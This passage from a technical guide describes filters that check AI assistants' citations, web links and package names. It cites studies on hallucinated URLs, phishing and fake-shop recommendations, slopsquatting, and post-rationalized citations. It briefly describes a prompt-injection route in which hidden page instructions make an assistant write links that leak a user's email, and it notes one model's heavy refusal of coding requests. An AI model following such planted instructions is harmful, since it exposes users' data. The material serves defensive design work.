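| The assistant retrieved the source | Exact match against the retrieval log | The search never returned the cited review |
| The quotation occurs in the source | Text match after cleaning | The review has "mostly dry", but the answer quotes "completely dry" |
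| The passage supports the claim | Verifier | The passage gives the weight of the Tarn 1 |
| The context doesn't change the meaning | Verifier with the surrounding text | The reviewer is quoting an advertisement |

**Was the source retrieved?** The filter looks up the cited identifier or address in the log of what the assistant read. The log should include the text as the assistant saw it, because a page may change before anyone audits the answer. A citation that isn't in the log may still be genuine, since models memorize some real pages. The filter can try to fetch the page and treat it as new evidence, though the address may be dead or invented.

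Sometimes a citation names the wrong source but links to one that contains the information. *Prompt matters*, which evaluated chatbots' medical answers, had a separate category for such links. The filter can repair such a citation by correcting the name.

**Does the quotation occur in it?** A simple text search rejects many genuine quotations because of differences in formatting. In one of the worked examples in Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), text extracted from a PDF has line breaks in the middle of sentences and a control character where the hyphen in "self-improvement" should be. The filter should clean both texts in the same way before it compares them:

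1. Convert curly quotation marks, long dashes and unusual spaces to plain ones.
2. Remove control characters and rejoin words that a line break has split.
3. Replace line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and ignore capital letters.
4. Look for the quotation as one continuous string. If it contains an ellipsis, look for the pieces in order and close together.

The cleaning must leave digits, decimal points and words such as "not" unchanged, because altering them can change a claim's meaning. A score for similar meaning can miss such changes, so it is a poor substitute for an exact match. *CoVeGAT* (Bader, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2025) found that its similarity score barely changed when "42 million" became "41 million", or when cause and effect were reversed in a long sentence. The test was artificial because it used automatic edits to 500 claims, but a filter for shopping advice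 has to catch this kind of change.

A match also means little if the quotation is too short. "Heavy rain" appears in almost any tent review, so the quoted words should include the figure or finding that the claim depends on. If the assistant paraphrased its source without quoting it, the filter skips to the next check.

Checking whether a cited passage supports a claim is ordinary answer verification, so it needs a verifier. CiteVerify checks a paper's abstract first and turns to the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the matter. Sadeghi and Khajavi report that many of the failures it finds are subtle. Some cited papers support a narrower claim than the one made, and others are general background presented as evidence for a prediction.

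Requiring a quotation can also make a filter reject true claims. Menick and colleagues point out that no short quotation will support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", even though a list of the presidents' occupations would. A filter should check such claims with a lookup or a calculation, and withhold them only if that fails.

A citation check should include whether the quote's context changes its meaning, because a quote taken out of context can appear to support a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative when they judged the answers alone. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted Wikipedia on the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial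 books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Both quotations are exact, and each seems to support its answer unless the reader notices that one comes from advertising and the other from fiction. Menick and colleagues explain that requiring a quotation made this problem worse. Hardly any pages say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model would have had little to quote in support of the true answer.

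The verifier needs the page's title, the nearest heading and a few sentences on each side of the quotation. It should check who made the statement, whether they meant it literally, and whether the page later qualifies or withdraws it. If the *Upland Kit Notes* reviewer wrote "Quillfell promises that the Tarn 2 stays dry through the heaviest rain", a quotation that starts at "the Tarn 2" would present the maker's promise as the reviewer's finding.

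Reading the whole page still won't reveal that the assistant picked the one favorable page out of ten. OpenAI's sample prompt forbids selective interpretation, but this is another instruction that nothing checks. Menick and colleagues suggest an opposing model that looks for quotations against the claim. A version that takes little compute is to run the verifier over the other pages in the retrieval log to see whether any contradicts the claim.

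### How often citations fail

The first large measurements came from early AI search engines. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), people judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). These systems are long out of date, but later studies found the same kind of failure in newer ones.

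Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a program called SourceCheckup that splits medical answers into statements and compares each statement with the sources cited. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported.

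*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024 preprint) reports that the automatic judgments agreed with doctors' 88% of the time. The 30% figure could therefore be off by several points, but it is too large to come mostly from judging errors. The preprint also found that web search largely eliminated invented addresses but did not solve the problem of unsupported claims.

GPT-4o's errors also seem to cluster within answers. If a typical answer had five statements, each with an independent 70% chance of being supported, about 17% of answers would be fully supported ($0.7^5$). The actual share was just over half. A filter that finds two unsupported claims in an answer should therefore check the rest more strictly.

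**Invented references** have received more attention in 2026, partly because they reached scientific conferences. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) includes 807 citations from 647 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected for fabricated references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes Ansari's analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, another such conference. Of these, 66 were invented outright and 27 mixed real and false details. Only one was plausible mainly because it fitted the topic, but all 100 combined several kinds of error, which may help explain why reviewers missed them.

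A checker can also mistake a flawed reference for a fabricated one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains demonstrably false details and repeated manual searches find no matching publication. A missing author or venue isn't enough. *CiteAudit* (2026) similarly distinguishes harmful fabrications from harmless slips. *Source or It Didn't Happen* labels each field of a reference separately, because a wrong title and a wrong DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) need different corrections.

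Labeling each field separately helps repair citations. In the studies that *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reviews, the title was the most accurate field in references to real works and the DOI the least. A filter that looks up only the DOI will reject many real papers. It should also search by title and author, and correct the DOI if it finds a clear match.

For an assistant that can search, unsupported claims are probably a larger problem than faulty references. In the FirstPrinciples reports, fewer than 2% of the citations had a faulty reference, but the cited source supported the claim in only 59% to 92% of cases, depending on the area of physics. These are one company's results from a single run, with a language model as the judge, but they are consistent with SourceCheckup's. In both sets of results, a filter that checked only whether the reference exists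 would miss most of the failures.

### Citing a source without using it

A citation can pass all four checks even if the source had no influence on the answer. A model may state from memory that the Tarn 2 weighs 1.4 kg and then search for a page that supports it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this **post-rationalization**. They define a citation as **faithful** if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected what the model wrote.

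By this definition, citations that a separate program adds after the answer is complete can't be faithful. Citations that the model writes itself may be, but nothing guarantees it. GopherCite is an example of the uncertainty, because it writes the answer $a$ before the quotation $e$. For a question $q$ and retrieved documents $c$, the probability of the pair is

$$P(a, e \mid q, c) = P(a \mid q, c) \, P(e \mid a, q, c)$$

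The documents can influence the answer through the first factor, but in the second the model chooses a quotation to fit an existing answer. Menick and colleagues say that their method does not try to ensure that the quotation is the reason for the answer.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They had it answer each question from five Wikipedia passages, with citations. They then took a short phrase that had received a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage, and ran the question again. The phrase alone isn't a claim about penguins, so the model shouldn't cite the altered passage for it.

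| Where they added the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had rated relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common. The figure for random passages was low even though the phrase was just as easy to find there, so the model wasn't simply matching words. It was much more likely to cite a passage on the right subject that contained the phrase. Some of those passages may have described the penguin without naming it, in which case the added phrase would have completed real evidence. The experiment also covers only a compressed version of one model, which is now old. Cohere's procedure has the model write the answer once without citations and then again with them, which makes after-the-fact citations more likely.

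When a clear source supports a single claim, the filter can release the claim whether or not the model relied on that source. For example, if a specification sheet gives a product's weight as 1.4 kg, the user can rely on the sheet even if the model did not.

Faithfulness matters more when the sources disagree. Suppose nine retrieved pages give the weight as 1.9 kg and one old page gives 1.4 kg. A model that works from the pages will probably detect the conflict, but one that has memorized 1.4 kg can cite the old page, and its citation will pass a check of that page alone. Comparing the claim with the other retrieved pages catches this case even if no one knows how the model arrived at its answer.

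Changing the weight on a copy of the cited page can reveal when an assistant ignores its sources, just as it reveals when a verifier answers from memory. Generating every answer twice would take a lot of computation, so this test works better as a periodic audit on a sample of questions, including some where the model's memory is probably outdated.

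## Checking web addresses

The tent draft gives quillfell-outlet.example/tarn-2 as the place to buy the tent. A citation check would skip this address because the draft doesn't cite it as evidence. Yet it could do more harm than anything else in the draft, because the user may enter a card number there. The filter has to check whether the page exists and who runs the site.

### Requesting the page

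An existence check for a web address, or URL, starts with the cheapest steps:

1. Copy the address from the draft character by character. Remove any tracking tags, which are codes at the end that record where a visitor came from.
2. Look up the **domain**, the part that somebody has to register, such as quillfell-outlet.example. If no registry lists it, the link can't work today, but an attacker could register the domain tomorrow.
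3. Request the page's headers, which describe the page without sending it. Some servers refuse such requests, so try the full page next. Follow any redirects and note where they end.
4. Read the status code in the reply. A 200 means that the server sent a page, and a 404 means that it has no page at that address.
5. After a 404, look for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages.
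6. After a 200, read the page. Then check who controls the domain, how old it is and whether anybody has reported it.

A 200 status code is weak evidence that a cited page exists. Some servers return their home page or a "not found" message with a 200 for any address, and domain dealers fill unused domains with advertisements. The filter should at least check the page for the name "Tarn 2".

A website that names a brand may be a fake shop. *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) reports that coding agents let almost anyone build a website. In 2025, the security company Netcraft counted 100,000 AI-generated sites that impersonated almost 200 brands.

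Requesting a page also carries some risk. For *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) had to read thousands of known scam sites. Their crawler requested headers first, under strict time limits, then downloaded only text, because other files could contain malware.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how opening a link can leak private data. The request sends the full address to the site, which may log it. If hidden instructions on a web page lead the assistant to write a link containing the user's email address, a filter that requests the link to see whether it works would send that email address to the attacker. The filter should therefore request only addresses it has first found in a public index or in the assistant's search results, and look up only the domain for the rest.

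### Blocked and ambiguous responses

Many working sites turn away automated visitors. They may return a 403 ("forbidden") or, if the requests come too quickly, a 429 ("too many requests"). In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found that, of 29,384 distinct addresses cited by three AI models, 20% gave neither a 200 nor a 404. They reopened 600 of these in an automated browser, which loads pages as an ordinary visitor's would.

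| First response | Addresses | Page opened | Site blocked the browser | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 403 | 383 | 15.9 | 83.8 | 0.3 |
| 429 | 110 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| No connection | 65 | 21.5 | 30.8 | 47.7 |
| Other codes | 42 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 76.2 |
| All | 600 | 32.0 | 57.0 | 11.0 |

After a 429 response, the filter should wait and try again, because almost all of these pages were fine. Reddit, for example, refused bulk checks of addresses that opened normally one at a time. When the connection failed, the page was dead about half the time, so it is worth trying again on another day.

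A 403 is harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues count a blocked page as "not dead", and most of the 403s came from real academic publishers. But a site that blocks robots may block them at every address, even those with no page. If an assistant invents an article number on a real publisher's site, the filter may get the same 403 as for a genuine article. Because the response confirms only that the site exists, the filter should look for the article elsewhere, such as in a catalog of publications.

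### Hallucinated and stale addresses

A missing page may have closed, or it may never have existed. Rao and colleagues call an address that doesn't work a **stale URL** if the Wayback Machine has a copy from any date and a **hallucinated URL** if it has none. The two need different repairs. A filter can replace a stale citation with the archived copy, but a hallucinated one casts doubt on the claim attached to it. (For a shop, an archived copy is no use to anyone.)

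The web addresses in the paper come from two sets of questions. The first has 100 research questions, answered by ten models that could search the web. The paper gives 53,090 addresses for this set, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes models that the analysis left out.

| Model | Addresses | Hallucinated (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
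| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | 402 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o Search | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

All ten models are well behind today's, so the differences between their hallucination rates are more useful than the rates themselves. The two Deep Research systems, which are search agents that write long reports, together hallucinated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the other eight models. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents may blend parts of real addresses as they combine sources. But Gemini's agent accounts for the whole difference. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, perhaps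 because it cites only pages that it opened.

Four OpenAI models had no stale addresses, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that these models made up every broken link instead of finding it in a search. That may be right, but a tracking tag on a real address could produce the same pattern if the archive holds only the plain address.

The second set has 168,021 addresses from the answers of three models, two of them newer, to experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2% of the addresses didn't work. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By field, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and Claude's rate reached 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

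The paper doesn't divide these failures into hallucinated and stale, so its headline range of 3–13% hallucinated comes from the first set alone. The addresses in the second set came from the records of the models' search tools, not the text of the answers, so the models had little chance to invent any, and most of the failures were probably old pages or temporary faults. An assistant that cites only its search results would therefore still need to check for dead links.

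The archive doesn't hold every page, so when a real page goes offline without an archived copy, Rao and colleagues' method counts its address as hallucinated. This raises the measured hallucination rate, yet they call that rate a lower bound and say the true rates are probably higher.

The size of this error depends on how complete the archive is. Let $H$ and $S$ be the measured shares of hallucinated and stale addresses, and let $c$ be the share of closed pages that the archive had saved. The real number of closed pages is then $S/c$, and the ones without a copy are hidden in $H$. Removing them gives

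$$\text{invented} = H - S\,\frac{1-c}{c}$$

If the archive had saved 80% of closed pages, the rate for OpenAI's agent would fall from 3.5% to about 1.9%, while the rate for Gemini's agent would still be 12.0%. If it had saved 65%, the rate for OpenAI's agent would fall to almost zero. The high rates would therefore stay high, but the low ones may come largely from real pages that nobody archived.

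Other errors make the measured rate too low. The study doesn't count an invented address if the server returns a 200 for everything, or if the site blocks robots. In the second set, between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's addresses returned a 403. If one in ten of those pointed to a page that never existed, the true rate would be 0.7 to 1.7 points higher. Because the errors in the two directions are of similar size, the published figures are better read as estimates than as lower bounds.

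A filter that looks up addresses in a web archive will fail to find some real pages. The product page of a small shop that opened last month, for example, may have no archived copy. Only for older and better-known sites is a missing copy good evidence that the address was invented.

### Letting the assistant repair its links

Rao and colleagues also released a tool, urlhealth, that runs these checks in 83 lines of code. It gives each address one of four labels:

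- **Live:** the server returned a 200.
- **Dead:** the server returned a 404, and the Wayback Machine has a copy.
- **Likely hallucinated:** the server returned a 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy.
- **Unknown:** anything else, including a 403 or no reply.

They gave the tool to three models, which answered 435 questions and could check and replace their links over several rounds. The table shows percentages of addresses, except in the last column.

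| Model | Broken without the tool | Broken with it | Live | Unknown | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1 | 0.1 | 88.9 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0 | 0.6 | 78.0 | 19.7 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 79.3 | 20.2 | 4.1 |

The paper gives inconsistent final rates. Its breakdown by label lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead or likely hallucinated, not 0.6%. The breakdown covers every address a model proposed, which may include some it later replaced. By either figure, the tool removed most of the broken links.

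This test measured only whether links work. A model can fix a broken citation by substituting any page that loads, so the filter has to check again that the new page supports the claim. The status of between 10% and 20% of the addresses remained unknown. For those, a filter can still check the domain without opening the page.

The tool worked much less well with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. The model called the tool but then proposed the same flagged addresses again, in one case over 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of its links still didn't work, and its answers still contained 48 hallucinated addresses. A filter shouldn't depend on the model to act on a warning. The program can itself delete any address that fails.

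### From invented addresses to hostile ones

An invented address is harmless until somebody registers it. In 2025, Netcraft tested how often models supply such addresses when asked for login pages, and reported the results in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. (Phishing is imitating a trusted organization to steal passwords or payment details.) Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands, using phrases such as "I lost my bookmark". The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses.

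In Netcraft's test, 34% of the domains were wrong, but the test counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. It therefore doesn't follow, as Netcraft concludes, that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave the right domain 99 times and a wrong one once, half of its domains would be wrong but only 1% of its users would be misled.

*Holiday Shopping on ChatGPT Raises Scam Concerns* (Captain, 2025) also cautions that the test found no active phishing sites among the wrong domains, and that Netcraft didn't say whether the models could search the web to check their answers.

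Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes a test from June 2026 that is closer to what users see. Netcraft put similar questions about large banks and retailers to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all with web search, and received 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. About 58 of the links (0.28%) were malicious, and they appeared in about 49 of the answers (1.7%).

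These links led to working sites that attackers controlled. In one answer, Copilot's first link went to a fake Wells Fargo login page, on a domain that misspelled the bank's name as "wellfargoss". AI-assisted search also recommended a fake shop when asked about the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

The 34% and 0.28% figures measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that the problem has shrunk by a factor of 100. The first is the share of distinct domains that didn't belong to the brand, and the second is the share of all links that were malicious. The kind of error also changed. A model without search guesses a plausible address, which often leads nowhere, while a model with search can find a page that a criminal built for it to find. Checking whether an address exists catches guesses that lead nowhere but misses these malicious pages, because they do exist.

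### Fake shops

Shopping questions seem to produce more bad links than login questions do. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. It asked about 151 brands, with questions such as which sites were best for buying a brand and whether it shipped abroad. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes the results, which *The Verge* reported first.

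Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, explains that "risky" is a broad category covering shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains that a criminal might take over. Podqi found a risky site in about 9% of all 6,795 answers. Of those, 57% recommended the site (about 5% of all answers), 34% gave the link without comment and 9% warned the user against it.

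The errors were most common, at 16%, for questions about international delivery or regional websites. Some assistants invented regional shops for brands that had none. In one answer, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Answers about well-known brands contained risky links about half as often as answers about smaller ones.

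The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. The assistants may have improved, but two rounds are too few to show a trend, so a filter's designer shouldn't rely on the lower figure.

In Britain, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that AI assistants were recommending copies of real retailers' websites. National Trading Standards, a public body that enforces consumer law, lists five of these copies in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. Four had domains that added words such as "london" or "officials" to the name of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley, and the fifth added a letter to the name of the home goods chain Dunelm. The sites took payment for products that never arrived, and AI recommendations brought them hundreds of visitors a day.

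National Trading Standards says criminals are "poisoning" the models, and cites research showing that a small number of malicious documents in the training data can compromise a model. But its examples don't show that this happened. An assistant with web search could find a copied shop the same way a person does, with no change to the model.

All of these figures come from organizations that stand to gain from them. Netcraft and Podqi sell protection to brands, and Ask Silver promotes its own free checker. They chose the questions and decided what to count as risky, and none of them measured how many people lost money. Captain, who had never received a blatantly wrong link from ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, doubted in 2025 that such links were a major risk. The 2026 tests weaken that view because they found working scam sites as well as unclaimed domains, but they don't measure how often ordinary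 shoppers encounter scam sites.

### Scam addresses in program code

A malicious web address inside a computer program can cause harm without anyone clicking on it. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a trading platform that has no official interface for programs. The script sent his wallet's secret key to a scam site posing as such an interface, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. The attackers had advertised the site in documentation on several websites that programmers trust. Netcraft found five more victims who had copied the malicious code into their own projects.

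Chen and colleagues tested whether this was an isolated case. They collected 28,570 pages that still loaded from two public lists of scam addresses. A language model read each page and wrote ordinary programming requests that such a page might answer. Four models, including the one that had written the requests, then wrote the code without web search, so every address in it came from their training or from the request. A program counted as malicious if any of three scam-detection services flagged an address in it.

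On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. Every request started from a scam page, so these rates don't apply to everyday programming.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues also report much higher figures from what they describe as a stress test. They selected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to write malicious code, then gave those requests to seven models released in 2025. The share that produced malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek's model. About a quarter of the requests named a scam address or domain.

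Much of Gemini's lead came from refusals. It refused 40% of the requests, and 22.3% of the programs it did write were malicious, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5. With a filter that checked the addresses, Gemini could have answered many of the requests it refused.

General safety filters did little against this problem. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Such filters are designed to detect harmful content, and a program that sends a request to an unfamiliar address looks like any other. Telling GPT-4o to search the web and check every address helped more, reducing the share of requests for which it produced malicious code from 50% to 29%.

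Chen and colleagues recommend extracting the addresses from the finished code and checking them against the detection services. This is sensible and would take little effort, but their study can't show how well it would work. They used those same services to decide which addresses were malicious, so a filter based on them would score perfectly on this test. The study does show that individual lists have gaps, since the maintainers of one major list added 62 domains that the team had reported.

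### Who controls the domain

If a page loads and appears on no blocklist, the filter can still check who runs the site. The first step is to find the registered domain, because its owner can put any name in front of it. For example, "wellsfargo.login-help.example" belongs to whoever registered "login-help.example".

Some domains host pages by millions of people. In Netcraft's 2025 report, Perplexity's first link for a Wells Fargo login was a fake page on Google Sites, where anyone can publish for free. The domain belongs to Google, so it is old, well known and reputable. For such platforms, the filter has to evaluate the page or account and ignore the domain's reputation.

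**Ownership.** Public registration records show when a domain was registered and through which company, but privacy services usually hide the owner's name. The padlock in a browser shows only that the connection is encrypted and that the site controls its own domain. Starting from the brand is often easier. A link to the outlet or a retailer listing on Quillfell's official website is much better evidence than anything on the outlet's own pages.

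A domain registered three weeks ago is a warning sign for a shop that says it has traded for 20 years. An old domain can still be unsafe, because criminals can buy abandoned ones. If the Wayback Machine's saved copies show a local bakery until 2024, then nothing, then a shop selling discount tents, the domain has probably changed hands.

**Reputation.** Besides checking blocklists, the filter can search for mentions of the shop on other websites. Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to shop online* describes becoming wary of retailers that claim a long history but have almost no presence outside their own websites. Those mentions must come from sources independent of the shop. F-Secure's *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam* describes a boutique with a glowing article in "Handcraft Weekly", which was actually a page on the scam site. A program can catch this by comparing the article's domain with the shop's.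 False reviews on genuine sites are harder to detect.

Malicious links are rare, so most of the links that even an accurate filter flags will be good. If a filter caught 90% of malicious links and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, then among the 20,706 links in Netcraft's June test it would catch about 52 of the 58 malicious links and flag about 206 good ones. About four out of five flagged links would be good, so the filter shouldn't label a flagged shop a scam. It can label the shop's operator as unconfirmed, or offer a safer link.

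### Four rules for releasing a link

An operator may prefer a simple rule to a collection of warning signs. Four are in use or under discussion.

Rao and colleagues suggest allowing an assistant to give only addresses it has visited, as a way to prevent invented ones. This requires only a log of its visits, but it doesn't block scam sites that the assistant finds in a search. When F-Secure's tester gave ChatGPT's shopping tool a description of a sweater from an advertisement and part of the shop's name, the tool found the scam boutique and presented its product.

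The filter keeps a list of brands and their official domains and releases a link only if its domain matches the brand's exactly. A rule that only looked for the brand's name would let the Russell & Bromley copies through. Exact matching is the strongest rule for banks, where the user nearly always wants the bank's own site. It works badly for shopping because it rejects every honest independent retailer, and small brands may not be on the list.

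**Blocklists** reject addresses that somebody has already reported. They rarely block honest shops, so they are a good minimum check, but they miss a new scam until somebody reports it.

The last rule is to use **an independent web index**, a record of addresses that a crawler has found on the public web. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI's crawler adds each address it encounters to a list of addresses ChatGPT may open. The user sees a warning and has to give permission before ChatGPT opens any other address, according to *OpenAI explains how its AI agents avoid malicious links* (2026).

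OpenAI built this check to stop links from leaking private data, and it suits that purpose because an address that contains one user's secrets won't be in a public index. It isn't meant to show that a site is trustworthy. A scam shop can be in the index too, because its owner wants customers and so will want crawlers to find the site.

The rules give different results for the tent draft's link, depending on what is really at the address.

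| Rule | If nobody has registered the domain | If it is a working copy of a real shop | If it is an honest shop that opened last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited addresses only | Stops it | Passes it if a search found it | Passes it if a search found it |
| Exact match with Quillfell's domain | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Blocklists | Pass it | Pass it until somebody reports it | Pass it |
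| Independent index | Stops it | Passes it once a crawler has found it | Passes it once a crawler has found it |

Only the exact-match rule blocks the copied shop, but it also blocks the honest one. The other rules can't reliably distinguish between them, and checking the domain's age doesn't help because both are new.

Quillfell's website may settle the matter. If it lists the outlet among its retailers, the filter can release the link. If it doesn't, the filter should replace the link with Quillfell's page for the Tarn 2 and tell the user that it couldn't confirm the outlet. An honest outlet would lose a sale and the user might miss a discount, but both are minor harms compared with sending a card number to a thief.

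## Checking software package and product names

Some recommendations include the name of a specific item, such as a software package to install or a tent to buy. Package names are easier to check because public registries list them, so a program can look up any name in about a second. Consumer products have no complete registry.

### Packages that models invent

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name. Most Python packages come from a registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. The command "pip install" followed by a Python package's name downloads that package, and the installation can run any code the publisher put in it.

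If a model invents a package name, the install command normally fails and does no harm. But an attacker can register the name, fill the package with malicious code and wait for the model to recommend it to somebody else, an attack known as slopsquatting. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), the word came from a conversation with Seth Larson, a Python developer, about the logs that registries keep of failed requests. Those logs could show which missing packages developers try to install, and so which names would be most useful to an attacker.

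An early experiment showed that people install packages that AI models make up. As Durnas recounts in *What is Slopsquatting?*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed in early 2024 that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli, which didn't exist. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name, and it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

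Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues set the standard baseline in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), for which they had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names. In a later summary, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the same researchers report that about 45% of the invented names came back every time they repeated the prompt. This repetition makes the attack practical because an attacker can find out in advance which names to register.

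Those models are now old, and in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer ones and collected 199,840 answers. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it named, and the one open model was no worse than the others. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list useful packages, while Churilov took names only from the answers themselves.

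The five models had 104 invented names in common. Four belong to a section of npm that only one organization can use, but an attacker who registered one of the available names could reach users of several companies' assistants at once. Churilov's pipeline for finding such names cost only about $1,160 to run, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

How often users encounter invented packages depends heavily on the request. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) reports none in 1,134 programs that six models wrote for realistic tasks with well-known libraries. In Churilov's data, 2–3% of package mentions were invented names when the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and about 5% were when a language model wrote the questions. A filter will therefore find few invented names in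 answers to routine programming requests and more in answers to unusual ones.

### How to look up a package

Churilov's checking procedure is a good starting point for a filter because it doesn't force every name into "real" or "invented":

1. Discard text that isn't a package name, such as file paths, placeholders and modules that come with the programming language.
2. If a name appears only in an import line, check whether it belongs to a real package with a different install name. For example, programs write "import cv2" to use a package called opencv-python. Keep any name that appears in an install command, because the command will fetch whatever has exactly that name.
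3. Look the name up in two ways. Churilov used two separate PyPI interfaces for Python, and the npm registry plus an independent index for JavaScript.
4. Record a status code of 200 as "exists", 404 as "absent" and anything else as "unknown".
5. Repeat both lookups at least 12 hours later. Call the name absent only if all four results agree on it, and unknown if the two methods disagree.
6. If the package exists, compare its creation date with the time of the model's answer. A package that is older than the answer was real. If it is newer, the model invented the name and somebody registered it afterwards.

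Of the 2,464 names that reached the lookups, only 21 ended up classified as unknown. Churilov also searched a public database of malicious packages and kept a separate category for names whose packages the registries had removed.

A live filter can't wait 12 hours, so it has to act on the first pair of lookups. It also needs a rule for lookups that fail. When a lookup fails, Hillah and colleagues' detector gives the name a 50% probability of being invented, but they assumed such names were real when they labeled their test data. A filter for install commands shouldn't make that assumption, because it would then let every invented name through during a registry outage.

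The date comparison has to change too, since any package that a live filter finds was registered before the check. The filter can instead compare the package's registration date with the end of the model's training data. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as hallucinated if somebody first registered it after that date. If the date isn't public, the cutoff is 90 days before the model's release. A model can't have learned about a package that didn't exist yet, so a match with a newer package is a coincidence or a trap. This reasoning doesn't apply if the assistant found the package in a search or the user mentioned it first.

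### Errors in the checker

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used package lists from 2025 and counted the import names of real packages as invented. Correcting these errors and some smaller ones lowered every model's rate of invented package names by about a fifth.

| Model | Invented mentions, old checker | Invented mentions, new checker | Answers with an invented package, new checker |
|---|---|---|---|
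| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
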